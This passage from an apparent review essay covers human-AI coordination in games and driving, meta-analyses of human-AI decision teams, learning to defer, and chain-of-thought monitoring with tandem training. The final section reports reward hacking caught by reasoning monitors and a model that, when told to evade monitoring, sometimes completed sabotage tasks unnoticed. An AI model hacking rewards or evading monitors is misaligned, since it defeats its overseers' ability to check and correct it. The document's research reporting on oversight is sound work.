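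The unskilled partners were essential. Without the early and middle versions, the agent's average with a stand-in for a human player fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that a later method, which also trains with varied, imperfect partners, worked well with 40 people. In chess, early checkpoints predict weak players' behaviour poorly. Practice partners apparently don't need to predict it well, as long as they are varied enough as a group that a person's behaviour won't be completely unfamiliar to the agent.

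The comparison varied the number of training partners as well as the use of human data. The agent trained without human data had 96 partners, while the agent trained with it had only one, a model that blended everyone who had supplied games into a single average player. That model also learned from a third less data than Carroll's. A richer human model might have done better.

### Human data in harder kitchens

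Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, compared the two approaches again, with 80 people and nine agents. They used the hardest of the original kitchens and a new one with both onion and tomato soup, where a wrong ingredient can spoil the dish. In the new kitchen, training with a simple human model did best of the older methods and beat three that use varied artificial partners, which contradicts Strouse's result.

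Their method combines the two sources. One network learns to summarise how a partner plays as a short list of numbers, and a second turns any such list back into a partner. New lists produce partners that were not in the original collection. In the two-soup kitchen, an agent trained with partners generated this way from an artificial population scored 88, compared with 64 for one trained with the population itself.

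The researchers then adjusted the networks using 20 to 50 human games and generated partners mostly from the region where the human players' lists fell. The resulting agent was the best in both kitchens, beating the strongest older method by 60% in one and 43% in the other. Generating partners from the human games alone improved on the simple human model in only one kitchen. The artificial partners were numerous and varied, and the few human games let the researchers focus on the variation that mattered.

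The variety among artificial practice partners also depends on what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse's method still added onions, producing worthless mixed soup. All its practice partners had learned to maximise the score, so none preferred tomatoes. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method could produce poor partners when people's aims differ from the game's reward.

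A method that succeeds in one kitchen may not succeed in another. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that forces artificial partners to adopt incompatible conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with the method's agent than with an expert human partner. When Liang and colleagues tried the method in the two-soup kitchen, the artificial partners never learned to use tomatoes, and the agent did badly with people.

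The newest study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), varies the kitchens as well as the partners. The agent practises with artificial partners at different stages of training, in thousands of randomly generated kitchens. It also has to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which requires some expectation of what the partner will do. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen, the agent scored higher than five earlier methods, four of which had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptable.

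This agent also learned to estimate its partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict an artificial partner's stage of training from the agent's internal activity, and its predictions became more accurate as a game went on. In games with people, the players it classed as most advanced also reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the match was only approximate. In one situation, the agent chose a different pot for its onion when its partner was less trained, so that at least one soup would get finished. An agent can therefore form a rough model of human skill without seeing any human games. The study did not include an agent trained on human data, so it can't show whether such data would have helped.

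### Search that stays close to human play

These agents use human play as practice material. Another approach keeps a model of human play in use while the agent chooses its moves. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, start with a network that imitates people and then search for better moves, with a penalty for departing from the imitation. The agent chooses its move probabilities π to maximise

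$$U(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

Here *u*(*a*) is the expected value of move *a*, and τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would play it. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the same kind of penalty that Allie's search uses, and λ again sets its weight. If the values are fixed, the best probabilities are

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

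If the human policy τ gives every move equal probability, this is the noisy-choice model from economics, with 1/λ measuring precision. Otherwise, τ adds information about which wrong moves people tend to make.

In a hypothetical position with three possible moves, half of players make a tempting mistake, 45% play a sound, familiar move, and 5% find a slightly better move that looks strange.

| Move | Chance of winning | People who play it | Agent, λ = 0.1 | Agent, λ = 0.01 |
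|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting mistake | 30% | 50% | 4% | 0% |
| Familiar move | 60% | 45% | 81% | 6% |
| Strange move | 65% | 5% | 15% | 94% |

With the larger weight, the agent mostly avoids the mistake but still prefers the familiar move. Its average chance of winning is 59%, compared with 45% for the people it imitates. Cutting the weight to a tenth adds only another 5 or 6 points, and the agent then nearly always plays a move that one person in twenty would choose. That gain is worthwhile against an opponent, but when a partner has to understand the move, the harm from playing such an unusual one may outweigh it.

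Jacob and colleagues first tested how well such a search predicts human moves. They added 50 simulated continuations per move to the original Maia chess networks and to a Go network trained on professional games. The table gives the share of human moves that each version predicted.

| Players | No search | Best penalty weight | Smallest weight tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
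| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The last column shows why search made Maia's predictions worse in 2020. The search used an ordinary engine's settings, which let it stray too far from human play. With a suitable weight, search improved the predictions, most of all for stronger players, and won more than 85% of games against the same networks without search. *Chessformer* has since reported that Maia-3, which does not search, predicts chess moves more accurately than earlier systems, so the method's lasting value is probably in playing well with people.

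### Diplomacy against people

Diplomacy is a good test of this because it mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players fight for control of a map of Europe, and all move at once. A player can rarely advance without another's support. In the version researchers use most, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Jacob and colleagues found that a small penalty improved both the agent's score against other programs and its predictions of human moves, compared with no penalty. With a larger penalty, the agent predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much.

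Bakhtin and colleagues then used the penalty during self-play as well as during games. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as staying close to human play to varying degrees, with penalty weights drawn from a range. Its own weight is small, which leaves it freer to choose the best response to human-like play.

Two versions played in a tournament with 62 people, along with two other agents for comparison. One, DORA, had learned from self-play without human data. The other, BRBot, had learned to respond as well as possible to an imitation of human players, which is essentially Carroll's method. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An average player scores 14.3%.

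| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, larger penalty in training | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus, smaller penalty in training | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

DORA's method had been superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. With six people, DORA did slightly worse than average. The 10-point gap between DORA and BRBot is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. Diplodocus's lead over BRBot is well within the margin of error, and Bakhtin and colleagues make no strong claim about it. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

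Starting from human data is not enough if the agent then trains freely. Bakhtin and colleagues tested an agent that first learned to imitate people and then trained by ordinary self-play. It drifted away from human play and scored 15% against a mixed group of programs, about half of Diplodocus's score. The penalty prevents this drift because it applies throughout training.

Related methods have also worked in Hanabi. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports two large experiments in which an agent kept close to human play did better with people than one trained only to respond to a model that imitates them. According to the paper, the method's main limitation is that it needs a large amount of human data.

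### Driving

A four-way stop is a convention too, and a self-driving car that invented its own solution would be dangerous even if that solution worked well among copies of the car. *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky, 2024) applies the same kind of penalty to simulated drivers. They trained in self-play, with a small penalty for departing from a policy learned from 30 minutes of human driving. They reached their destinations 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time. They also coordinated better with human driving than drivers trained without the penalty, especially where cars had to react to one another. But the human cars in these tests were recordings, so they couldn't respond to the simulated drivers.

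A newer result suggests that training on human behaviour is not always necessary. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained simulated drivers over 1.6 billion kilometres without any human data, and the resulting drivers beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, some of which used recorded human traffic. Driving needs less human data than one would expect, perhaps because lanes, signals and rights of way already settle many questions that two cooks in a kitchen have to settle between themselves.

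### Which tasks need human data

Human data seems to matter most when many conventions would work equally well and the score doesn't show which ones people use, as in Hanabi and Diplomacy. Any task that involves language is an extreme case. Human data also matters when people want something the score leaves out, as with the cook who avoids onions. It matters least in small tasks such as the original kitchens, where a few dozen artificial partners can cover most of what a person might do.

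The evidence is fairly strong that an agent trained only with copies of itself is badly prepared for cooperation, because separate teams found this with real people in Overcooked and Diplomacy. It is much less certain whether training on human data works better than training with varied artificial partners. The two studies that tested both approaches with people disagree. Both used Overcooked, and in each the researchers' own new method came first. The Diplomacy tournament doesn't answer the question because it included no agent trained with a deliberately varied population.

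The human models in Overcooked were also trained on very little data. Carroll's used about 16 games per kitchen, while each of the original Maia networks used 12 million games. None of the Overcooked models could be set to a particular skill level, as Maia can. A fairer test would train the human model on thousands of games by players of known ability and compare it with varied artificial partners in a game too complex for those partners to cover. No published study appears to have done this with people.

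## When do a person and an AI decide better together than either alone?

A doctor and a diagnostic AI more often answer the same question than divide the work, so someone has to combine their answers into one decision. On average, such pairs do better than the person alone (augmentation) but worse than the better of the two alone, so they don't achieve complementarity. Two large reviews measure both differences.

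Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and pools 1,955 results from 420 papers. The two collections hardly overlap. Both use a measure called Hedges' *g*:

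$$g = J \times \frac{\text{team's mean score} - \text{comparison's mean score}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

*J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. Dividing by the standard deviation puts accuracy, speed and quality on one scale.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone (complementarity) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

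If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 2026 figures mean that people score about 5 points higher with an AI than alone, but 3.5 points lower than whichever of the two does better alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that augmentation is easy when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person only has to follow the AI every time.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the −0.35 is based on far fewer results than the +0.53. The results also vary widely. About 93% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

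### Which teams do better?

Relative ability mattered most in the 2024 analysis. Teams beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two alone (*g* = +0.46), but did much worse than the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Teams also did worse on decisions between fixed options (−0.27) than on creative tasks such as writing (+0.19), though the creative figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

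In the update, teams that divided the work into subtasks did better by both standards. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. The newer comparisons are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately without correcting for the number they tried, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

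In the 2024 analysis, teams did no better when the AI explained its answers, but in the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that explanations help only people who can find out whether the AI was right. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that the typical experiment had one session, about 30 questions, no practice and no feedback. In only ten of the papers, researchers told participants the correct answers during the experiment.

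Teams given explanations but no feedback did worse than their better member alone (*g* = −0.31). Teams given both did better (+0.30), although this figure comes from 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations. No experiment had randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Still, people in ordinary jobs use the same system for months, while an experiment with 30 questions and no feedback gives participants little chance to learn when to trust it.

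Automation made the update possible, but it also limits how much readers can trust the details. AI agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent from another model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, though it couldn't open some of those papers. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in another 30 papers, but with a sample that small, up to about 10% of papers could still contain errors. The two model families may also make the same mistakes, which weakens their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

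The estimated gain over people alone, +0.53, may be too high. Small experiments reported larger gains, which often means that disappointing results went unpublished. The shortfall against the better member shows no clear sign of this problem. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the shortfall to −0.20 but doesn't eliminate it.

### How high can a team score?

Suppose a person is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 10%. A team that always picks one of their two answers must fail whenever both are wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for how often that happens:

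$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_A + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_A(1-e_A)} = 0.02 + 0.12\rho$$

Here *e*_H and *e*_A are the error rates of the person and the AI, and ρ is their error correlation, or how strongly they tend to be wrong on the same cases. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0. With these error rates, ρ can't exceed 0.67, which it reaches when the person makes all of the AI's errors.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Highest possible team score | Disagreements the team must resolve correctly to match the AI |
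|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 98% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 77% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The last column comes from counting cases. If errors are independent, then out of 100 questions, the person and the AI are both right on 72, only the AI is right on 18, only the person is right on 8, and neither is right on 2. They disagree on 26 questions, and the AI is right on 18 of those, or 69%. To beat the AI, the team has to choose correctly more often than that when the two disagree, so the person must overrule the AI correctly more often than mistakenly.

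Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues that show how much it matters which answer people choose when they disagree with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. If people's errors were independent of the AI's in both tasks, people who disagreed with the AI about a review chose the right answer about 60% of the time, but would have been right 69% of the time if they had always followed the AI. With birds, they chose correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues think the likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on their own opinion.

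When a person and an AI make correlated errors, the team's highest possible score is lower and it is harder for the team to outperform the AI alone. An adviser that imitates its user's errors therefore adds little. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) contrast making an AI's predictions independent of people's with building models that mimic human thinking. Imitation would help an adviser only if the familiarity of its errors made people much better at judging its answers.

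The calculation assumes that the team always settles on an answer that either the person or the AI had already given. On questions with many possible answers, discussion might produce a new one. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) includes this possibility in what complementarity can mean.

### Freestyle chess

Chess was once the favourite example of complementarity. In 2005, an online freestyle tournament allowed any combination of people and computers to enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, said they won because they directed the engines skilfully. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could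 beat a strong computer alone.

Engines in 2005 already outplayed nearly everyone, but they still misjudged some positions that people understood, such as blocked ones where a material advantage was worthless. People could find and correct some of these errors, partly by comparing several engines and looking more closely where they disagreed.

Both have become rarer as engines have improved. If the AI in the earlier example erred on 1% of questions instead of 10%, and its errors were independent of the person's, the person could add at most 0.8 percentage points to its accuracy. The person would have to resolve more than 96% of disagreements correctly to improve on the AI alone.

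Human-engine teams still compete in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. The great majority of top-level games now end in draws. This fits the view that people add little to a modern engine but doesn't prove it, since two engines without human help might draw just as often. A match between a team and the same engine playing alone on the same hardware would be a better test.

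### Predicting who will be right

A model of the person can still help if the system uses it to decide whether to take the person's answer or the AI's. The AI can predict where a person tends to go wrong without making the same mistakes.

The simplest version is learning to defer. An AI either answers a case itself or passes it to a person, who then decides. Older systems passed on any case where the AI's confidence was low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that this ignores how well the person will do. They train the AI to minimise

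$$(1-s)\,\ell(y, \hat{y}_{\text{AI}}) + s\,\ell(y, \hat{y}_{\text{person}})$$

where *s* is 1 if the AI passes the case on and 0 if it answers, *y* is the truth, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer. The older method replaces the second penalty with a fixed charge for passing, which is equivalent only if the person is equally reliable on every case.

Suppose an AI is 70% sure about one scan and 90% sure about another, and its doctor reads scans like the first correctly 60% of the time and scans like the second 97% of the time. If the AI passes on every scan it is less than 80% sure about, the doctor gets the first and the AI keeps the second. Each scan then goes to whichever of them is more likely to misread it. Madras and colleagues give the example of melanomas without pigment, which an AI may detect badly and a doctor even worse.

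Their method can also reduce unfairness, because the AI can learn to hand over fewer cases from a group that the decision-maker treats unfairly. They tested it with simulated decision-makers, since records of real decisions were hard to obtain, and found that it improved accuracy, fairness or both.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, made the idea easier to use with modern networks. Their method needs only a sample of an expert's past decisions. It adds "defer" to the network's list of possible answers and treats that answer as correct on every training case that the expert got right. They proved that their training objective is consistent, meaning that it leads to the best possible division of cases between the model and the expert, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Practical systems meet neither condition, and Campagner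 and colleagues cite later work showing that finding the best division is computationally infeasible in general.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends deferral to several people with different strengths. In one test, three groups of people had labelled the same images, and the researchers added errors to the labels so that each group was reliable only on certain categories. The system learned to send images to the groups better suited to label them. This is easier than real work because the added errors made the groups' strengths unusually distinct.

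Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, went further by training the AI's own answers together with its decisions about when to ask. For each case, the AI chooses a number *q* between 0 and 1 for how much to rely on the person, and training reduces

$$\ell\big(y,\; q\,h + (1-q)\,m\big) + c\,q$$

Here *h* is the person's answer, *m* is the AI's and *c* is the penalty for asking the person. Where *q* is close to 1, the AI's own answer barely affects the result, so training does little to improve it there. Training instead focuses on cases that are hard for people, and the AI's errors become less like theirs.

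In another version, the system includes a model of the person. One network predicts the correct answer from the case, another predicts what the person would answer, and a third predicts the correct answer from both the case and the person's answer. The system consults the person only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose an AI estimates a 70% chance that a tissue slide is free of cancer, and a pathologist is right 90% of the time whether or not cancer is present. Asking the pathologist raises the expected accuracy from 70% to 90%. If the AI is already 95% sure the slide is free of cancer, asking does not improve expected accuracy. Even if the pathologist said "cancer", the chance of cancer would rise only to about 32%, and the AI's best guess would stay the same. Asking could still help if missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, since a 32% chance might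 then justify treatment or another test.

Wilder and colleagues tested their methods on galaxy images labelled by volunteers and on slides from breast cancer patients, read by pathologists under time pressure. The combined systems beat both people and machines alone. Joint training helped most when the AI was too small to learn the whole task, or when some errors were more serious than others. Because the tests used previously recorded human answers, they could not show whether people who see only the cases an AI finds difficult would tire or become less careful.

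### Training an AI to be a good adviser

In learning to defer, the system chooses who decides, but in most experiments and many jobs the person does. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, therefore tried to train an AI to account for how people use advice.

They assume that a person sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the problem unaided. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs β, and solving costs an extra λ in time and effort. If the person solves a proportion *a* of problems correctly, accepting is worthwhile when the AI's confidence is at least

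$$a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

In their main test, the person is always right, but there is a penalty of 0.5 for solving the problem and 1 for a mistake. The person therefore ignores the AI whenever its confidence is below a threshold of 75%, so its accuracy on those cases makes no difference. In theory, an AI could help more by getting some of those cases wrong if that let it be right and confident on others.

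Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of model to maximize the team's expected payoff and compared them with models trained in the usual way. Expected payoff was higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, though the AI was often less accurate. On an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the idea, expected payoff rose from 0.52 to 0.63 while the AI's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%.

The payoff from the actual decisions fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all 8 that used real data on credit, reoffending or deaths in hospital. A correct answer has a higher expected payoff when the AI is more confident. It scores 0.6 at 80% confidence and 0.9 at 95%, although the person accepts the answer and earns 1 in both cases. Training can therefore raise the expected payoff by making the AI more confident, without improving any decision.

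Retraining can make a model less useful, as it did on one set of credit records. The ordinary model was 73% accurate and had an expected payoff of 0.487, slightly below the 0.5 expected if the person solved every case. The retrained model had low confidence in every case, which left every decision to the person. But the decisions people made with the ordinary model would have had a payoff of 0.575, so retraining removed useful advice.

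The argument that an AI should be most accurate where people rely on it is still sound. Bansal and colleagues tried every possible simple model on smaller versions of six datasets and found some with better actual payoffs in four of them, but the gains on real data were tiny. Their simulated users trusted the AI's confidence completely and were equally good at every problem, so the study can't show how real people would respond.

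A less ambitious approach, which requires only a rough model of the user, is to adjust an existing AI's balance of errors to suit them. *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes research in which changing how often the AI correctly raised an alarm, or correctly raised none, helped teams most when the change suited the person's strengths and weaknesses. A doctor who rarely misses a tumour but often suspects one that isn't there would need an AI that is good at ruling tumours out.

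### Combining the two answers

A statistical formula can combine a person's answer with an AI's, so that nobody has to decide which to trust. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 4,800 distorted photographs in 16 categories, such as bears and bicycles. They collected almost 29,000 answers from 145 people, who rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks assigned a probability to every category.

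Their method treats the person's answer and the AI's probabilities as noisy evidence of an image's true category. It estimates from training images how reliable each source is at each level of confidence and how closely the two tend to agree, then calculates the most probable category for a new image.

Suppose the AI gives "bear" 55% and "dog" 45%, and a person answers "dog" with high confidence. If people give that answer for 90% of dogs and 5% of bears, Bayes' rule raises the chance of a dog to 94%. If the confidence is low, and people give that answer for 40% of dogs and 30% of bears, the chance is only 52%. (This simplified version treats the two sources as independent, whereas the full method allows for their correlation.)

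The table gives the accuracy of the combined answers, averaged over the five networks:

| Information used | Mildest distortion | Strongest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers alone | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| Both kinds of confidence and typical errors in each category | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The last row adds a model of which categories people and networks tend to confuse. It raised accuracy by 0.6 points on the clearest images and 2.6 on the most distorted. This is direct evidence that modelling human mistakes can improve a joint decision, though using each side's confidence helped more.

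Steyvers and colleagues also compared mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of networks. The underlying scores of a person and a network correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. These are not error correlations, so they don't fit the formula used earlier. As a result of the lower correlation, a network could sometimes help a person more than a second person could, even when the network was less accurate than the person it helped. Mixed pairs beat both other kinds only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. One of the weakest networks added too little to make up for its mistakes.

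Pooling has since worked on medical questions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because the two made systematically different errors. Adding one AI model to a group of doctors improved accuracy, as did adding a doctor to a group of models. A computer combined the answers, so the study shows how much the doctors' opinions added to accuracy, but not whether doctors would have used the AI's diagnosis well if they had seen it.

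### Doctors who see the AI's answer

In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own.

These two mistakes can push in opposite directions. Suppose the chance of disease is 50% before the scan, and the radiologist and the AI each put it at 80% after the scan. If they had independent evidence, the combined chance would be 94%. If both are reacting to the same faint shadow, it is still 80%. Radiologists who overlook this shared evidence will be too sure when the AI agrees, while those who give the AI too little weight will ignore it when it detects something they missed. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn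 to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help, which is in effect a recommendation for deferral.

Other radiologists have trusted AI too much. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, some of which were wrong. Radiologists who were right about 80% of the time with good suggestions were right only 20–45% of the time with bad ones. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

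General-purpose models have produced a similar gap. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without it had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Models have improved greatly since then, so a doctor with AI now needs a higher score to outperform the AI alone.

A better AI can even make the person less useful. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022), recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Campagner and colleagues found a related pattern in seven clinical case studies, which they call the dominance trap. When the AI is far better than the doctors, they stop correcting it, so the team can no longer beat the AI. Some teams tended to follow the AI's mistakes but still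 did better than either the doctors or the AI alone, provided that the doctors and the AI erred on different cases.

Doctors may also become less able to correct an AI after relying on it. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of 19 experienced specialists in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. After AI assistance became routine, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so the cause is uncertain. If relying on AI does reduce skill, a team that beats the AI in a short trial may no longer beat it a year later.

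A hospital also has to consider how much accuracy the team gains and how much effort that takes. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity ignores both, since it only compares whether the team is more accurate. If a radiologist spends twice as long on every scan to make the pair half a percentage point more accurate than the AI, the pair has achieved complementarity, but the radiologist might save more patients by using the extra time to read other scans.

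## Does training with a weaker partner make AI reasoning easier to oversee?

A doctor who sees only an AI's diagnosis has little to go on when deciding whether to overrule it. Current language models can offer more because they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can check this reasoning for mistakes or cheating, even if they are less capable than the model that wrote it. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, during coding tasks. GPT-4o could effectively spot reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task.

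This kind of oversight fails if the reader can't follow the reasoning, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent that.

### Why good reasoning can be hard to follow

Developers improve reasoning largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is the same whether or not a reader can follow the steps. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained this way, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages.

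Removing the strangeness by making a model write as it did before training may also make it worse at solving problems. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that trace part of the improvement from training to the words where the trained model departs furthest from the original.

A recent example is the shorthand that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra invents while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes one plan: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms, and the plan lists, in order, the changes to make to them. ARC Prize could work this out with the game in view, but someone who saw only the notes could not understand the line.

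The shorthand comes from notes that Astra selected to carry from one turn to the next. Outsiders, including ARC Prize, cannot see its full reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its notes, and 98.6% when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. The notes therefore probably leave out much of what the model uses.

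*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A proof in plain English that skips its hardest step is legible but has poor coverage. Astra's notes seem to fall short on both.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks fewer safety rules than Sol when not told to evade monitoring. According to Fortune (2026), part of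 Astra's reasoning isn't in natural language, because of a design that saves computing power. Clearer writing can't make that part readable.

### Writing a solution together

Before developers could tell a model to be clear, or train it on examples of clear reasoning, they would have to define clarity, which differs between readers and subjects. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method adapted from the coin-flip chess game. The model in training, called the senior, has to write its solutions together with a weaker partner, called the junior.

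Both models see the same problem and the same unfinished solution. A coin flip decides which model writes each word, so each writes two words on average before the other takes over. They can't consult each other. When the solution is complete, a program checks the final answer. If the answer is right, training makes the senior more likely to write that way again. Training never changes the junior, so the pair can only improve if the senior adapts.

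When the senior starts a clever argument that the junior doesn't recognise, the junior will often get the rest wrong. West and colleagues give the example of proving that the first *n* whole numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A strong model might begin by defining a generating function, an advanced technique that many readers wouldn't know how to continue. A proof that begins by checking the case *n* = 1 is much easier for the junior to take over.

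They tested the method on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, with two versions of an old language model, Llama 2. The senior had trained on GSM8K's solutions and solved 39% of the test problems. The junior, which had not, solved 24%. The senior had also learned from those solutions to repeat every calculation inside double angle brackets, a notation the junior didn't use.

| | Before tandem training | After 20 updates |
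|---|---|---|
| Senior's answers that use the notation | 99% | 0% |
| Problems the senior solves alone | 39% | 33% |

The loss of accuracy seems to come from the simple training method, which used only successful attempts and so gradually favoured easy problems. When West and colleagues trained the senior by the same method without a junior, its accuracy also fell, from 40% to 34%, but 99% of its answers still used the notation, so it was training with the junior that made the notation disappear. A refined method that also used failed attempts prevented most of the loss in accuracy, and the notation still disappeared.

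The senior could even learn to change languages. When the junior worked in German, French or Serbian, the senior stopped using English within 50 updates. With a junior working in Bulgarian, this took 80. In other tests, the two models started in different languages, and the senior usually switched to English for a while before settling on the junior's language, even when neither model had been told to use English. Early solutions that mixed two languages apparently confused both models, and those that drifted into English succeeded more often.

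These results show that a senior adapts to its junior's style, but they have two weaknesses as evidence that its reasoning becomes easier to understand. First, training in the main experiments reinforced every word of a successful solution, including the junior's. The senior may therefore have dropped the bracket notation partly by copying the junior, which could happen even if the notation never caused a failure. The refined method gave the junior's words less weight, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Second, the notation is easy to learn, and dropping it is much easier than making a difficult argument clear.

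### A harder test

Jiao and colleagues applied tandem training to competition maths, using a newer model and a now-common kind of reinforcement learning. Their senior and junior both started as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Only the senior was trained, so any difference in ability between them arose during training.

For each problem, the pair writes eight solutions. The program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training compares it with the average of the eight. If only two are right, they are far above average and training makes their wording much more likely. The six wrong ones are slightly below average and become a little less likely. Training minimises

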